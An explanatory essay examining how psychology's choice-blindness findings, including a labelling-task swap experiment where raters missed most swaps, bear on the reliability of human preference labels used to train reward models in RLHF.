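# What choice blindness implies for collecting human preference data for AI training

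## How preference labels are collected and what choice blindness is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it as part of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

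Choice blindness is a finding from psychology that people often fail to notice when someone hands them an option they rejected as though they had chosen it. Many then explain why they chose it. RLHF relies on people's reported choices, and sometimes on their reasons, so the finding is relevant to what the training records contain. How relevant it is depends on how developers collect the records and on what the psychologists showed.

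### From a click to a score

A comparison starts with a prompt. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of asking two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem uses neat rhyming couplets, and the other rhymes more loosely. No fact settles which is better. The rater (a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs) reads both and clicks on one.

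Some interfaces record only which response the rater picks. Others also have the rater mark how strong the preference is, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces the rater to lean one way. An interface may also include a box for notes or for a justification, which is the rater's written reason for a preference. In the interface Anthropic used for its early chatbots, the rater talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes and an overall rating. Ordinary users also give preferences when they choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side or press a thumbs-up button.

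A preference label is the stored record of which of two responses a rater preferred. It usually consists of the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes discarding the rating of how strongly the rater preferred a response as the most common practice. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. "Slightly better" and "much better" therefore tend to become the same label in the training data. Rankings are also split into pairs. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

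Paid raters are usually given long written instructions, agreed between the developer and the data vendor, that cover priorities and awkward cases. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, in which the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Lambert considers it an open question whether raters in this setting follow the instructions or their own values.

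The labels then train a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

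If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label it computes a loss, a penalty for having found the recorded choice improbable:

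loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label records A as the winner and 1.31 if it records B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss, which means widening the reward margin (the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other one). The formula treats a label the same way whether the rater was sure, had no real preference or clicked the wrong button. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the higher-scoring ones. A label can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw.

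### What the method assumes about raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three assumptions behind this procedure: the rater has a preference between the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions.

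Other comparisons fit less well. A rater who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia may form a view while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. A rater asked to score a routine greeting may have no view and answer because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Two raters with firm views can also interpret "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and the other for emotional support.

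Raters don't have to be consistent for the method to work. The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as probabilistic, and in the example above, more than a quarter of them go to the lower-scoring response. But the model does assume that the difference in scores behind those choices is fixed. Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers in practice make the stronger assumption that a preference stays the same whatever the wording, setting or rater, so one label per pair is enough.

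This is hard to settle from agreement rates alone. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022 from its work on helpful and harmless assistants, Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters, where coin-flipping would give 50%. If every pair has a better response, and researchers and raters each find it independently and with equal skill, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time, so pooling votes would work well. But the same 63% could arise because the researchers and raters wanted different things, or because raters had no view on a large share of the pairs, and extra votes would not fix either problem.

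Lambert's lecture is more critical of reducing preferences to a single number. The usual justification for doing so is a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires preferences to obey a handful of axioms, including that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling and shift with context. That undermines the theoretical justification for a single score, but it does not show that the scores are useless, and Lambert's own textbook calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

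### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick, leaving 354 swap trials (trials in which a person receives the rejected option as the chosen one). Participants noticed 46 of these swaps, or 13%, at the time. Including swaps they identified only in the interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed one. Participants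 detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces looked less alike. They explained the swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the faces they had really chosen. Some reasons could only apply to the swapped face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited dark hair. This is confabulation, which means sincerely explaining a choice with a reason that did not produce it. Other reasons could only apply to the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

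Participants had no reason to suspect a swap, so the 13% figure describes people paying relaxed attention in a setting they trust. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. Ordinary labelling is fairly similar to the experiment, since raters have little reason to suspect that the screen will show a choice they didn't make.

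### Where developers still use human labels

Human preference labels play a smaller part in AI training in 2026 than they did in 2022, but the large developers still use them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about the same model for the European Union, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or AI systems supplied the preferences. Chats that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also go into training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) explicitly names human-preference data as part of the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, which runs up to Gemini 3.5 Flash,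 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same wording. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers as one of three main sources for its models, a category much broader than preference labels.

These documents show that developers still use human feedback, but not how much. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

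For tasks where a computer can check the answer, developers have largely moved to rewards that need no rater. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against its tests. Some preference pairs now come from automatic checks too. If the prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can decide which of two poems complies. Choice blindness doesn't affect these checks, because no person is choosing. Training can also combine automatic checks with human preferences, as it did for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers ran a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and in the last stage they mixed such problems with general requests scored by reward models trained on preferences.

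For questions without a checkable answer, the main substitute is feedback from another AI model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest large-scale version, a language model reads a written principle and two responses, then picks the response that fits the principle better. These labels train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic still describes the later training of Claude Opus 5 as aimed at the values in its constitution. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. If the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture. An AI judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) then marks the response against the list.

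Largely because of cost, Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels later. His rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. Choice blindness is relevant to the claim of low bias, which depends on raters' errors mostly pointing in different directions and canceling out in a large dataset. Human labels are also most useful for matters such as tone and taste, where there is no correct answer to check a label against.

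### What the finding might put in doubt

The most concrete worry is an error in the stored label. If a software fault reverses "chosen" and "rejected", the natural person to catch it is the rater who made the choice, but someone who accepts the wrong photograph may well accept the wrong paragraph. Wu ran a version of the swap on a labelling task, and raters missed 91% of the swaps. However, a missed swap does not by itself make a label wrong. In the face experiment, the experimenter knew which face each person had chosen before making the swap.

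Doubting the preference behind the label is harder to justify. A person who will defend either of two faces may never have had a strong preference between them. They may also have had a clear preference and forgotten it within seconds, or noticed something odd and assumed the mistake was their own. These possibilities have quite different consequences for training, and researchers cannot tell them apart from a detection rate.

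The evidence about stated reasons is more direct. Johansson and colleagues found people giving fluent, specific reasons for a choice they had not made, so a justification's fluency and detail are weak evidence that it describes why the rater made the choice. The justification may still be useful as an accurate description of the response.

The labelling screen may not be neutral. The experimenter changed what people said about their own choices by changing what he showed them, and the same research group later shifted people's voting intentions by secretly reversing their survey answers. The order of the responses on a labelling screen, the wording of the question, and whether the scale allows a tie could also influence raters. If these features push most raters the same way, collecting more labels makes the reward model reproduce that bias more consistently.

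## Swapped choices in a preference-labelling task

Raters judge text rather than faces, often on subjects they have no stake in. Wu tried the swap on this kind of task, using comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

### How the experiment worked

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. Participants had to be fluent in English, work on a desktop computer and have an approval rate of at least 95% on the site. As far as they knew, they were evaluating AI responses.

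Each person judged 20 pairs of responses, drawn at random from a pool of 300. Responses were between 50 and 500 characters long, so the longest had perhaps 90 words. The two responses in a pair could be quite similar, because Wu's filter removed a pair only if editing about a tenth of the characters or less would turn one response into the other.

On each of the 20 trials, participants saw a conversation with two responses side by side and clicked the one they thought was better. Ten trials ended there. On the other ten, the screen changed for 0.8 seconds and then showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a box for the participant's reason. Six of these pages showed the response the participant had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and no copy of the other response, so participants could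 notice a swap only by remembering what they had picked. The software blocked pasting and did not accept reasons that were too short, too repetitive or not in English.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected, even though two in five of the justification pages they saw were false.

Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps missed, which matches a standard formula for 200 independent trials. But these trials came from 50 people, and a person who objects once is more likely to object again. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, calculates its intervals with a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. In Wu's study, all 18 objections came from 11 people, and a rough allowance for that clustering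 lowers the bottom of the interval to around 83% to 85%. The correction is small, and most swaps still passed without an objection.

### What participants wrote

A missed swap could mean several things, so Wu also sorted the 200 written reasons by which response they described.

| What the reason matched | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response, because the participant objected | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
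| The response really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped-in response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither response in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The participant who wrote about Columbus had picked a response that discussed his aims. The page then showed the other response, which didn't contain the details the participant praised. The participant's reason is a good account of the original choice, but it was attached to the wrong text. Wu's first round of coding had only two labels, "detected" and "confabulated", and this reason went under "confabulated" because it contained no objection. That label seems wrong to me, since the participant plainly remembered something about the response they had chosen.

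The participant may have assumed the page showed the right response and written from memory without rereading it, or may have noticed the swap and answered the question as intended.

The "list of steps" reason cannot explain the participant's choice, because the response on the page contained a step-by-step list and the response they had chosen did not. Clear confabulation of this kind is what makes choice blindness striking. It occurred in 42 of the 200 swaps, less than a quarter as often as non-detection. About twice as many reasons (87, counting the objections) showed some knowledge of the real choice.

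It is hard to tell from the 71 generic reasons whether participants noticed the swap. A participant could write "Good response. I like it" after noticing the swap, after missing it, or without reading the page.

Language models did most of this sorting. Two models agreed on every case when judging whether a participant had objected, which isn't surprising when the task is to spot a sentence like "this is not the answer I selected". Deciding which of two similar responses a reason refers to takes more judgement. Four models made the first pass without knowing which swaps participants had detected, and a manual check then changed three borderline cases. Three more models reviewed the reasons that seemed to match the swapped-in response, and moved 13 of them by majority vote. If all 13 left that category, as Wu's description suggests, it first held 55 reasons and the review removed almost a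 quarter of them. The review did not cover the other categories, so it could not find confabulations that the first pass had missed. The 21% is best treated as approximate.

An older experiment gives some support for it. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked 98 people in Ireland to build five imaginary pension portfolios each from written descriptions of funds, then secretly replaced one fund in each of two portfolios. Of the explanations for 115 swaps that participants missed, about 62% described the original fund, 20% contained details that contradicted it, and 18% were vague, irrelevant or missing. In one of the clearest confabulations, a participant who had picked a fund of American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia.

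Excluding objections, 38% of the explanations in Wu's study fit the original choice, 23% fit the swapped-in response and 39% were generic. The confabulation rates in Wu's study and the pension study are close, although participants in the pension study were explaining several funds at once and had more reason to rely on memory. Three people independently checked the sorting of the pension explanations into six categories and agreed 71% of the time, which shows that people find this kind of coding difficult too.

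### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected the response shown. Criticising the response wasn't enough, even though it is odd to criticise something you supposedly just picked as the better option. A participant who thought "that's strange" and carried on also counted as having missed the swap.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested how often people do this. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. For eight pairs, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected, for five seconds, before they explained their choice aloud. Afterwards the researchers told participants that some photographs had been swapped,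 gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order, and asked them to mark the swapped pairs.

Participants had mentioned 56% of the swaps. On the sheet, they marked 84% of the swaps and wrongly marked about 3% of the other pairs. Even among the swaps they had not mentioned, they marked 83%. The ten participants who had never mentioned a swap did as well on the sheet as everyone else.

Participants had fairly mundane reasons for keeping quiet about swaps. Of 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected a fault in the experiment. Nine of the ten who had reported nothing assumed that the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway.

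The researchers also measured pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, including swaps they didn't mention. This fits silent noticing but doesn't establish it, and it is weaker evidence than the sheet. An earlier group of choice-blindness researchers saw the same widening but attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues' first experiment also had only 16 usable recordings of swaps that participants neither reported nor marked on the sheet, too few to conclude much about those swaps.

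The second experiment, in which 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of faces, gave a less dramatic result. Participants reported 60% of swaps, but marked only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with 9% of pairs with no swap. Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of unreported swaps. That estimate comes mostly from the colour photographs, which supplied 115 of the 135 cases.

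The face result probably understates how often participants noticed a swap without saying so, though, because the faces were easy to forget. Participants marked only 53% of the swaps they had complained about. If they forgot the silently noticed swaps at the same rate, and marked unnoticed swaps as often as they marked ordinary pairs, they had noticed a little under half of the swaps they didn't report.

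There is no equivalent estimate for chatbot responses, but applying Grassi and colleagues' coding rule to Wu's data could raise the detection rate from 9% to as much as 43.5%. They counted an explanation as a report if it clearly referred to the original choice, even without a complaint, so many of the 69 reasons like the Columbus one could count as detections. The 43.5% is an upper limit because some of the participants who gave those reasons had probably not read the page closely enough to notice anything.

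People who notice a swap but don't report it can also be miscounted as confabulating. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap in the photograph experiment said they had knowingly given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen. They were going along with the task, whereas people who confabulate believe the reasons they give. We can't tell from a written sentence about a list of steps whether its author believed it.

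Some participants may notice a swap and not report it, but that cannot explain every case. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, told participants in an online experiment to look out for false feedback. Some still accepted options they had not chosen. People with that instruction have little reason to hide a swap they have noticed, so at least some of the failures to notice must be real. The result also casts some doubt on Johansson's expectation, after the face experiment, that most people looking for swaps would catch them.

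Wu answers the covert-detection objection by arguing that a doubt the rater doesn't voice leaves the stored label unchanged. This is a good reply if the concern is faulty records. If the software stores the wrong response and the rater assumes they misclicked and doesn't report it, the wrong label enters the training data just as it would if the rater had noticed nothing.

But the reply only defends a claim about reporting. Wu also argues that people's awareness of their own preferences fails to catch the change, and noticing the change without reporting it is evidence against that. The distinction matters in practice too, because an easy way to correct errors could only help raters who notice them.

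### Whether raters trust the system

People who think they pressed the wrong key are trusting the computer over their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken that trust in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In all three experiments, participants chose one face from each of 15 pairs on a screen, with swaps on trials 7, 10 and 14. They explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". In the first two experiments, one button read "I chose the other card".

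The first experiment used 77 students. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error appeared after trial 8, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He behaved confidently with one group and told the other that he lacked the skills for this kind of problem. The third group saw no error. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap the gap was no longer statistically significant.

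In the second experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticised the laboratory. On the first swap, 25% of those who had heard the criticism reported the change, compared with none of those who had heard the praise. By the third swap, the two groups' reporting rates were almost equal.

The third experiment is the closest to Wu's because it recruited its 442 participants through Prolific. The only difference between groups was a welcome message that made the research team seem more or less experienced. People who read the less flattering message reported more of the first swaps, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test and disappeared on later swaps. They also raised slightly more false alarms, claiming a change on 3.9% of ordinary trials, compared with 2.4% in the other group.

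Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a weak sense that something is wrong, and that people speak up only when this sense passes a threshold. Doubts about the researchers lower the threshold. The extra false alarms fit this account, because a person who is readier to complain will sometimes report a swap that didn't happen.

Trust seems to have a modest influence. Even after meeting the incompetent researcher, most students let the next swap pass. Other attempts to make people wary have had little effect. McLaughlin and Somerville gave half their participants a briefing that mentioned employers changing workers' pension choices without consent, but it had no detectable effect on how many swaps they caught. Marchant and colleagues also describe an eyewitness study in which warnings that errors might occur made detection faster but not more frequent.

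Wu's participants may have failed to report swaps because the page asked for a reason and offered no obvious way to report a problem. Marchant and colleagues' students had a button for reporting problems, but they used it for only about one swap in five in the first experiment and one in seven in the second.

Paid raters may have more to lose by objecting than these students did. Wu's participants needed a good approval record to take part, and workers who need one may prefer not to tell a client that its software is broken. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested it.

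### How far the 91% carries over to real labelling

The rate at which people object varies a great deal between swap experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | How participants could object | Swaps reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Printed photographs of faces | Aloud | 13% of 354 |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund in a pension portfolio | Aloud | 25% of 174 |
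| Marchant and colleagues, first experiment | Faces on a screen | With a button | About 20% of 231 |
| Marchant and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | With a button | 14% of 123 |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs | Aloud, or by describing the original choice | 56% of 328 |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Black-and-white faces | Aloud, or by describing the original choice | 60% of 184 |
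| Wu | Short chatbot responses | In the written reason | 9% of 200 |

Wu's figure is the lowest, but the strict coding rule partly explains that. The number of swaps also matters. Grassi and colleagues used eight per person, and people became more willing to speak up as the swaps added up. Only 10 of the 41 participants in the photograph experiment reported the first swap. A single recording error in real labelling is more like that first swap, whereas a persistent fault would give raters repeated chances to realise that the computer was at fault.

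Small changes in the material can also shift the detection rate. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting those they identified afterwards. So there's little reason to expect the rate for short 2022 chatbot responses to hold for two long answers about tax law or two versions of a computer program. Longer answers give a rater more to forget but also more distinctive features to remember, so the rate could be higher or lower.

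The layout of Wu's page probably made the swaps harder to catch. The page showed the rejected response alone, so raters had to remember the one they had chosen. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses in view. A rater there could compare the two texts and would find it much easier to notice that the wrong one was highlighted.

But Wu's participants also had an advantage over ordinary raters, because they saw their supposed choice again and had to write about it. In standard labelling, raters only click on their choice. Even when a task invites reasons, raters may not give many. The seven students who compared short stories made 2,520 judgements and wrote 112 justifications. Raters who aren't shown their stored choice can't catch a mistake in it, however good their memory is.

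Professional raters might also do better than Prolific participants. In the pension experiment, people who knew more about finance caught more swaps. Each extra correct answer on a short financial quiz was associated with a detection rate about eight percentage points higher, and each additional minute spent on a portfolio with a rate about four points higher. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a doctor with time to read medical answers carefully could be more likely to notice a swap than a member of the public comparing short replies on random subjects. Money alone may not be enough to improve detection. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher for correct answers, but the offer had no clear effect on how many swaps they reported.

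No other group appears to have repeated Wu's experiment on a labelling task, so the 91% comes from one sample of 50 people. The older experiments make it plausible that many raters would let a swap pass, but they used different materials and different definitions of noticing. A closer test would use experienced raters and full-length responses, keep both responses on the screen, and ask participants at the end which swaps they had noticed.

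## What a missed swap shows about the original label

Wu's participants accepted 91% of the swaps. It follows fairly directly that raters won't catch wrong records. There is also some evidence that accepting a wrong record changes how they judge later, though it comes from faces rather than text. The result could also mean that raters had no real preference in the first place. This possibility matters most for AI training, but a swap experiment is a poor way to test it.

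### Catching altered records

Suppose a software fault reverses the preferred and rejected responses in 2,000 of 100,000 labels, a 2% rate chosen for illustration. If raters saw all their stored choices on a page like Wu's and objected to 9% of the reversed ones, the developer could correct 180 labels, and 1,820 would stay wrong, or 1.8% of the dataset. The 91% is the share of alterations that raters miss, so it isn't an error rate for the labels.

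The number of reversed labels matters much more here than the detection rate. In a set of 100,000 labels, if the fault reversed 0.1% and raters caught 9% of those, 91 would stay wrong. If it reversed 2% and raters caught 43.5%, the most generous reading of Wu's data, 1,130 would stay wrong. Both calculations assume that raters see their stored choices again. Many interfaces never show them, and then all 2,000 errors in the second case would stay wrong.

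Eleven of Wu's 50 participants objected at least once after four swaps each, so a fault that affected everyone on a team several times would still probably produce a few complaints. The developer would have to take them seriously, even though most of the team had noticed nothing. A rare fault could easily produce no complaints, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the records are right.

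### Whether a missed swap means there was no preference

A person may really prefer one response and still not notice when given the other. If a missed swap meant that the person had no real preference, most labels would contain very little information about what people want.

Ghafouri and colleagues separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes because constructed preferences carry some information for training and non-attitudes carry none. A rater who constructs a preference might mark down a chatbot's neutral answer about a celebrity as evasive, then praise the same answer a week later as balanced. Both judgements reflect something the rater cares about. The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people answering the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several issues.

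A missed swap could come from either of these, or from neither. One way to find out is to check whether people who miss swaps make stable choices when nothing is swapped. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013) did this with 40 people, mostly students. Participants saw 15 pairs of faces for four seconds each and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, they also explained their choice and rated both faces out of ten. In three of those six, the experimenter had secretly handed them the face they rejected. They then went through all 15 pairs again, with no swaps.

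Participants picked the same face again on 93.3% of the unswapped pairs, but they missed about two-thirds of the swaps, even when the ones they identified only at the end are counted as detected. The experimenter decided which pairs to swap, so if missing a swap meant having no preference, participants should also have had no preference on about two-thirds of the unswapped pairs. They would have repeated those choices about half the time by chance. Even if they repeated every choice on the remaining third, the total would be about 67%, well below 93%.

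This comparison has a weakness because participants had explained and rated the faces in the unswapped pairs, which could have strengthened a weak preference. A second experiment included a group of 20 people who did neither. For six pairs, the experimenter openly gave them one of the two faces to look at for ten seconds. They later repeated 83% of their choices on these pairs. Some may have remembered their first answers, since little time had passed, but 83% is still hard to explain if they had no preference on most pairs.

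Johansson and colleagues also make a broader argument that a missed change doesn't prove there was no attitude. In one of their group's studies, people noticed only about half of the changes to their answers on prominent moral questions. If a missed change did prove there was no attitude, they argue, half the Swedish population would have no articulated view on the main moral issues of the day, which they find hard to accept. It is easier to accept than they suggest, since Converse found large numbers of people without stable views on well-known political issues. The consistency of the face choices is the better argument, although it applies only to faces.

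A person with a clear preference might miss a swap for several other reasons. One is that they may not have looked properly. Johansson and colleagues reject this explanation for faces, citing eye-tracking data in which participants looked at the swapped pictures as fully as at the others. It is more plausible for text, because a rater can look at a paragraph without reading it.

Memory accounts for some of the misses. Participants in the 2013 experiment spotted 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when the experimenter handed them the original face to rate. Seeing that face again couldn't have changed what they had preferred a minute earlier. Participants still missed most of the swaps with the original in hand, so forgetting what it looked like can't be the whole explanation.

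Trust also affects what people report, as Marchant and colleagues found with their incompetent researcher. Meeting him presumably did not strengthen the students' preferences among faces, so if the reporting rate can triple anyway, it is a poor measure of preference strength.

A missed swap is weak evidence about the original preference. Strong preferences probably make swaps easier to notice, so a high miss rate should raise some suspicion that the preferences were weak. But the faces in the choice blindness experiments were an easy case in one respect, because everyone has years of practice at judging faces, while few people have practice at comparing two chatbot answers about penetration testing.

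### Whether defending a swapped choice changes later ones

The 2013 experiment is also good evidence that a swap can change what people choose next. In the second round, participants picked their original face in 56.6% of swapped pairs, compared with 93.3% of unswapped pairs. When they had missed the swap, they picked their original face 43.8% of the time, slightly less often than the face they had first rejected. When they had noticed the swap, they picked their original face 82.5% of the time.

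The difference between missed and noticed swaps is hard to interpret because people with strong preferences may be more likely both to notice a swap and to stick to their choice. Comparing all swapped pairs with all unswapped pairs avoids this problem, because participants did not influence which pairs the experimenter swapped.

The swap experiment also avoids a problem with older studies. Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more, usually on the evidence that people rated an item more highly after picking it. In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that this pattern can appear without any change in liking. They had people rate paintings twice and only then choose between two of them. The second ratings had already shifted in favour of the painting they later chose. Ratings and choices are both imperfect measures of the same taste, so a later choice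 can help predict an earlier change in the ratings. In a swap experiment, the experimenter controls which face people believe they chose, so their existing taste can't explain the result in this way.

The change also showed up when participants rated the faces one at a time at the end. Rejected faces that the experimenter had passed off as chosen averaged 5.2 out of ten, compared with 4.6 for other rejected faces. Ratings of the faces participants had originally chosen did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Participants seem to have come to like the new face more without liking their original choice less.

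A simpler explanation is that participants looked at the swapped face for longer, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. The second experiment tested this by comparing two groups. One group experienced swaps but gave no ratings, and repeated 61.6% of their original choices on swapped pairs. The other was openly given the rejected face for ten seconds, and repeated 78.3%. Johansson and colleagues conclude that extra viewing time cannot be the mechanism. It could still contribute, because the difference is only just statistically significant, with 60 trials behind each percentage. The viewing group also repeated somewhat more choices (88.3%) after holding the face they preferred, although that gap could easily be chance.

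Johansson and colleagues think people work out what they like partly by observing what they have apparently done, much as an outsider would. Someone holding a photograph they believe they chose concludes that they must like it. The researchers can't say whether the belief alone is enough to produce this conclusion or whether people also need to explain the choice, because everyone who experienced a swap both held the belief and gave an explanation.

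This could happen in labelling only if a rater saw the altered record presented as their own choice, accepted it, and later judged the same responses again. A label that flips in a database after the click can't influence a rater who never sees it. The risk is higher on a review page that shows raters their recorded choice and asks them to justify it. It could also arise in a chat interface that continues from whichever response the system recorded as the winner.

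The effect could also mislead a developer who repeats old pairs to check raters' consistency. A rater who has accepted and defended a wrong record may pick the recorded response on the repeat. The faulty label would then match the new answer and pass the check. In the face experiment, participants chose the face they had originally rejected after 56% of missed swaps.

There is little evidence of a broader effect on raters' taste, which would be more worrying. The experiments tested the same faces again within a single session, so they don't show that a rater who defends one flowery poem by mistake will start to favour flowery poems in general.

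A milder version of this might happen without a fault. Johansson and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers A but picks B by chance could then come to prefer B. Asking raters to justify every choice might therefore make them more consistent when they repeat a comparison, without making their first answers more informative.

### Asking the same rater twice

Unswapped choices are more useful for judging ordinary labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, includes a small test of such choices. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that could draw on their personal memories with one that couldn't. They used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing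 their earlier ratings.

| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures are low given how favourable the conditions were. People were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had chosen 15 pairs per person from 100 candidates, favouring those with substantial differences that came from the use of memory. A typical pair in a training dataset could well be harder to judge.

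The scoring was strict, though, because a rater who answered "about the same" on the repeat counted as disagreeing. In the main study, 18% of the usable judgements were ties. Someone who used the tie option that often and otherwise chose sides at random would match their original side only 41% of the time, so 58.6% is further above chance than a comparison with the usual 50% suggests. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in six. It is less certain still because only ten people took part. If the gap is real, developers lose useful information when they turn both answers into the same label.

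What does 68% agreement imply about a single label? Suppose that a rater has a stable preference on every pair, and that each answer matches it with probability p. Leaving ties aside, two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each answer matched a stable preference 80% of the time (p = 0.8), two answers would agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). An 80% match rate is more encouraging than the raw 68% agreement, because two noisy answers disagree more often than each one is wrong. Still, about 20,000 of 100,000 such labels would differ from the rater's own preference, ten times as many as in the software fault example.

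The calculation assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent, but they may not be. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and a rater who misjudged an answer because of its length may do so again. Both would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, so the true figure could be below 80%.

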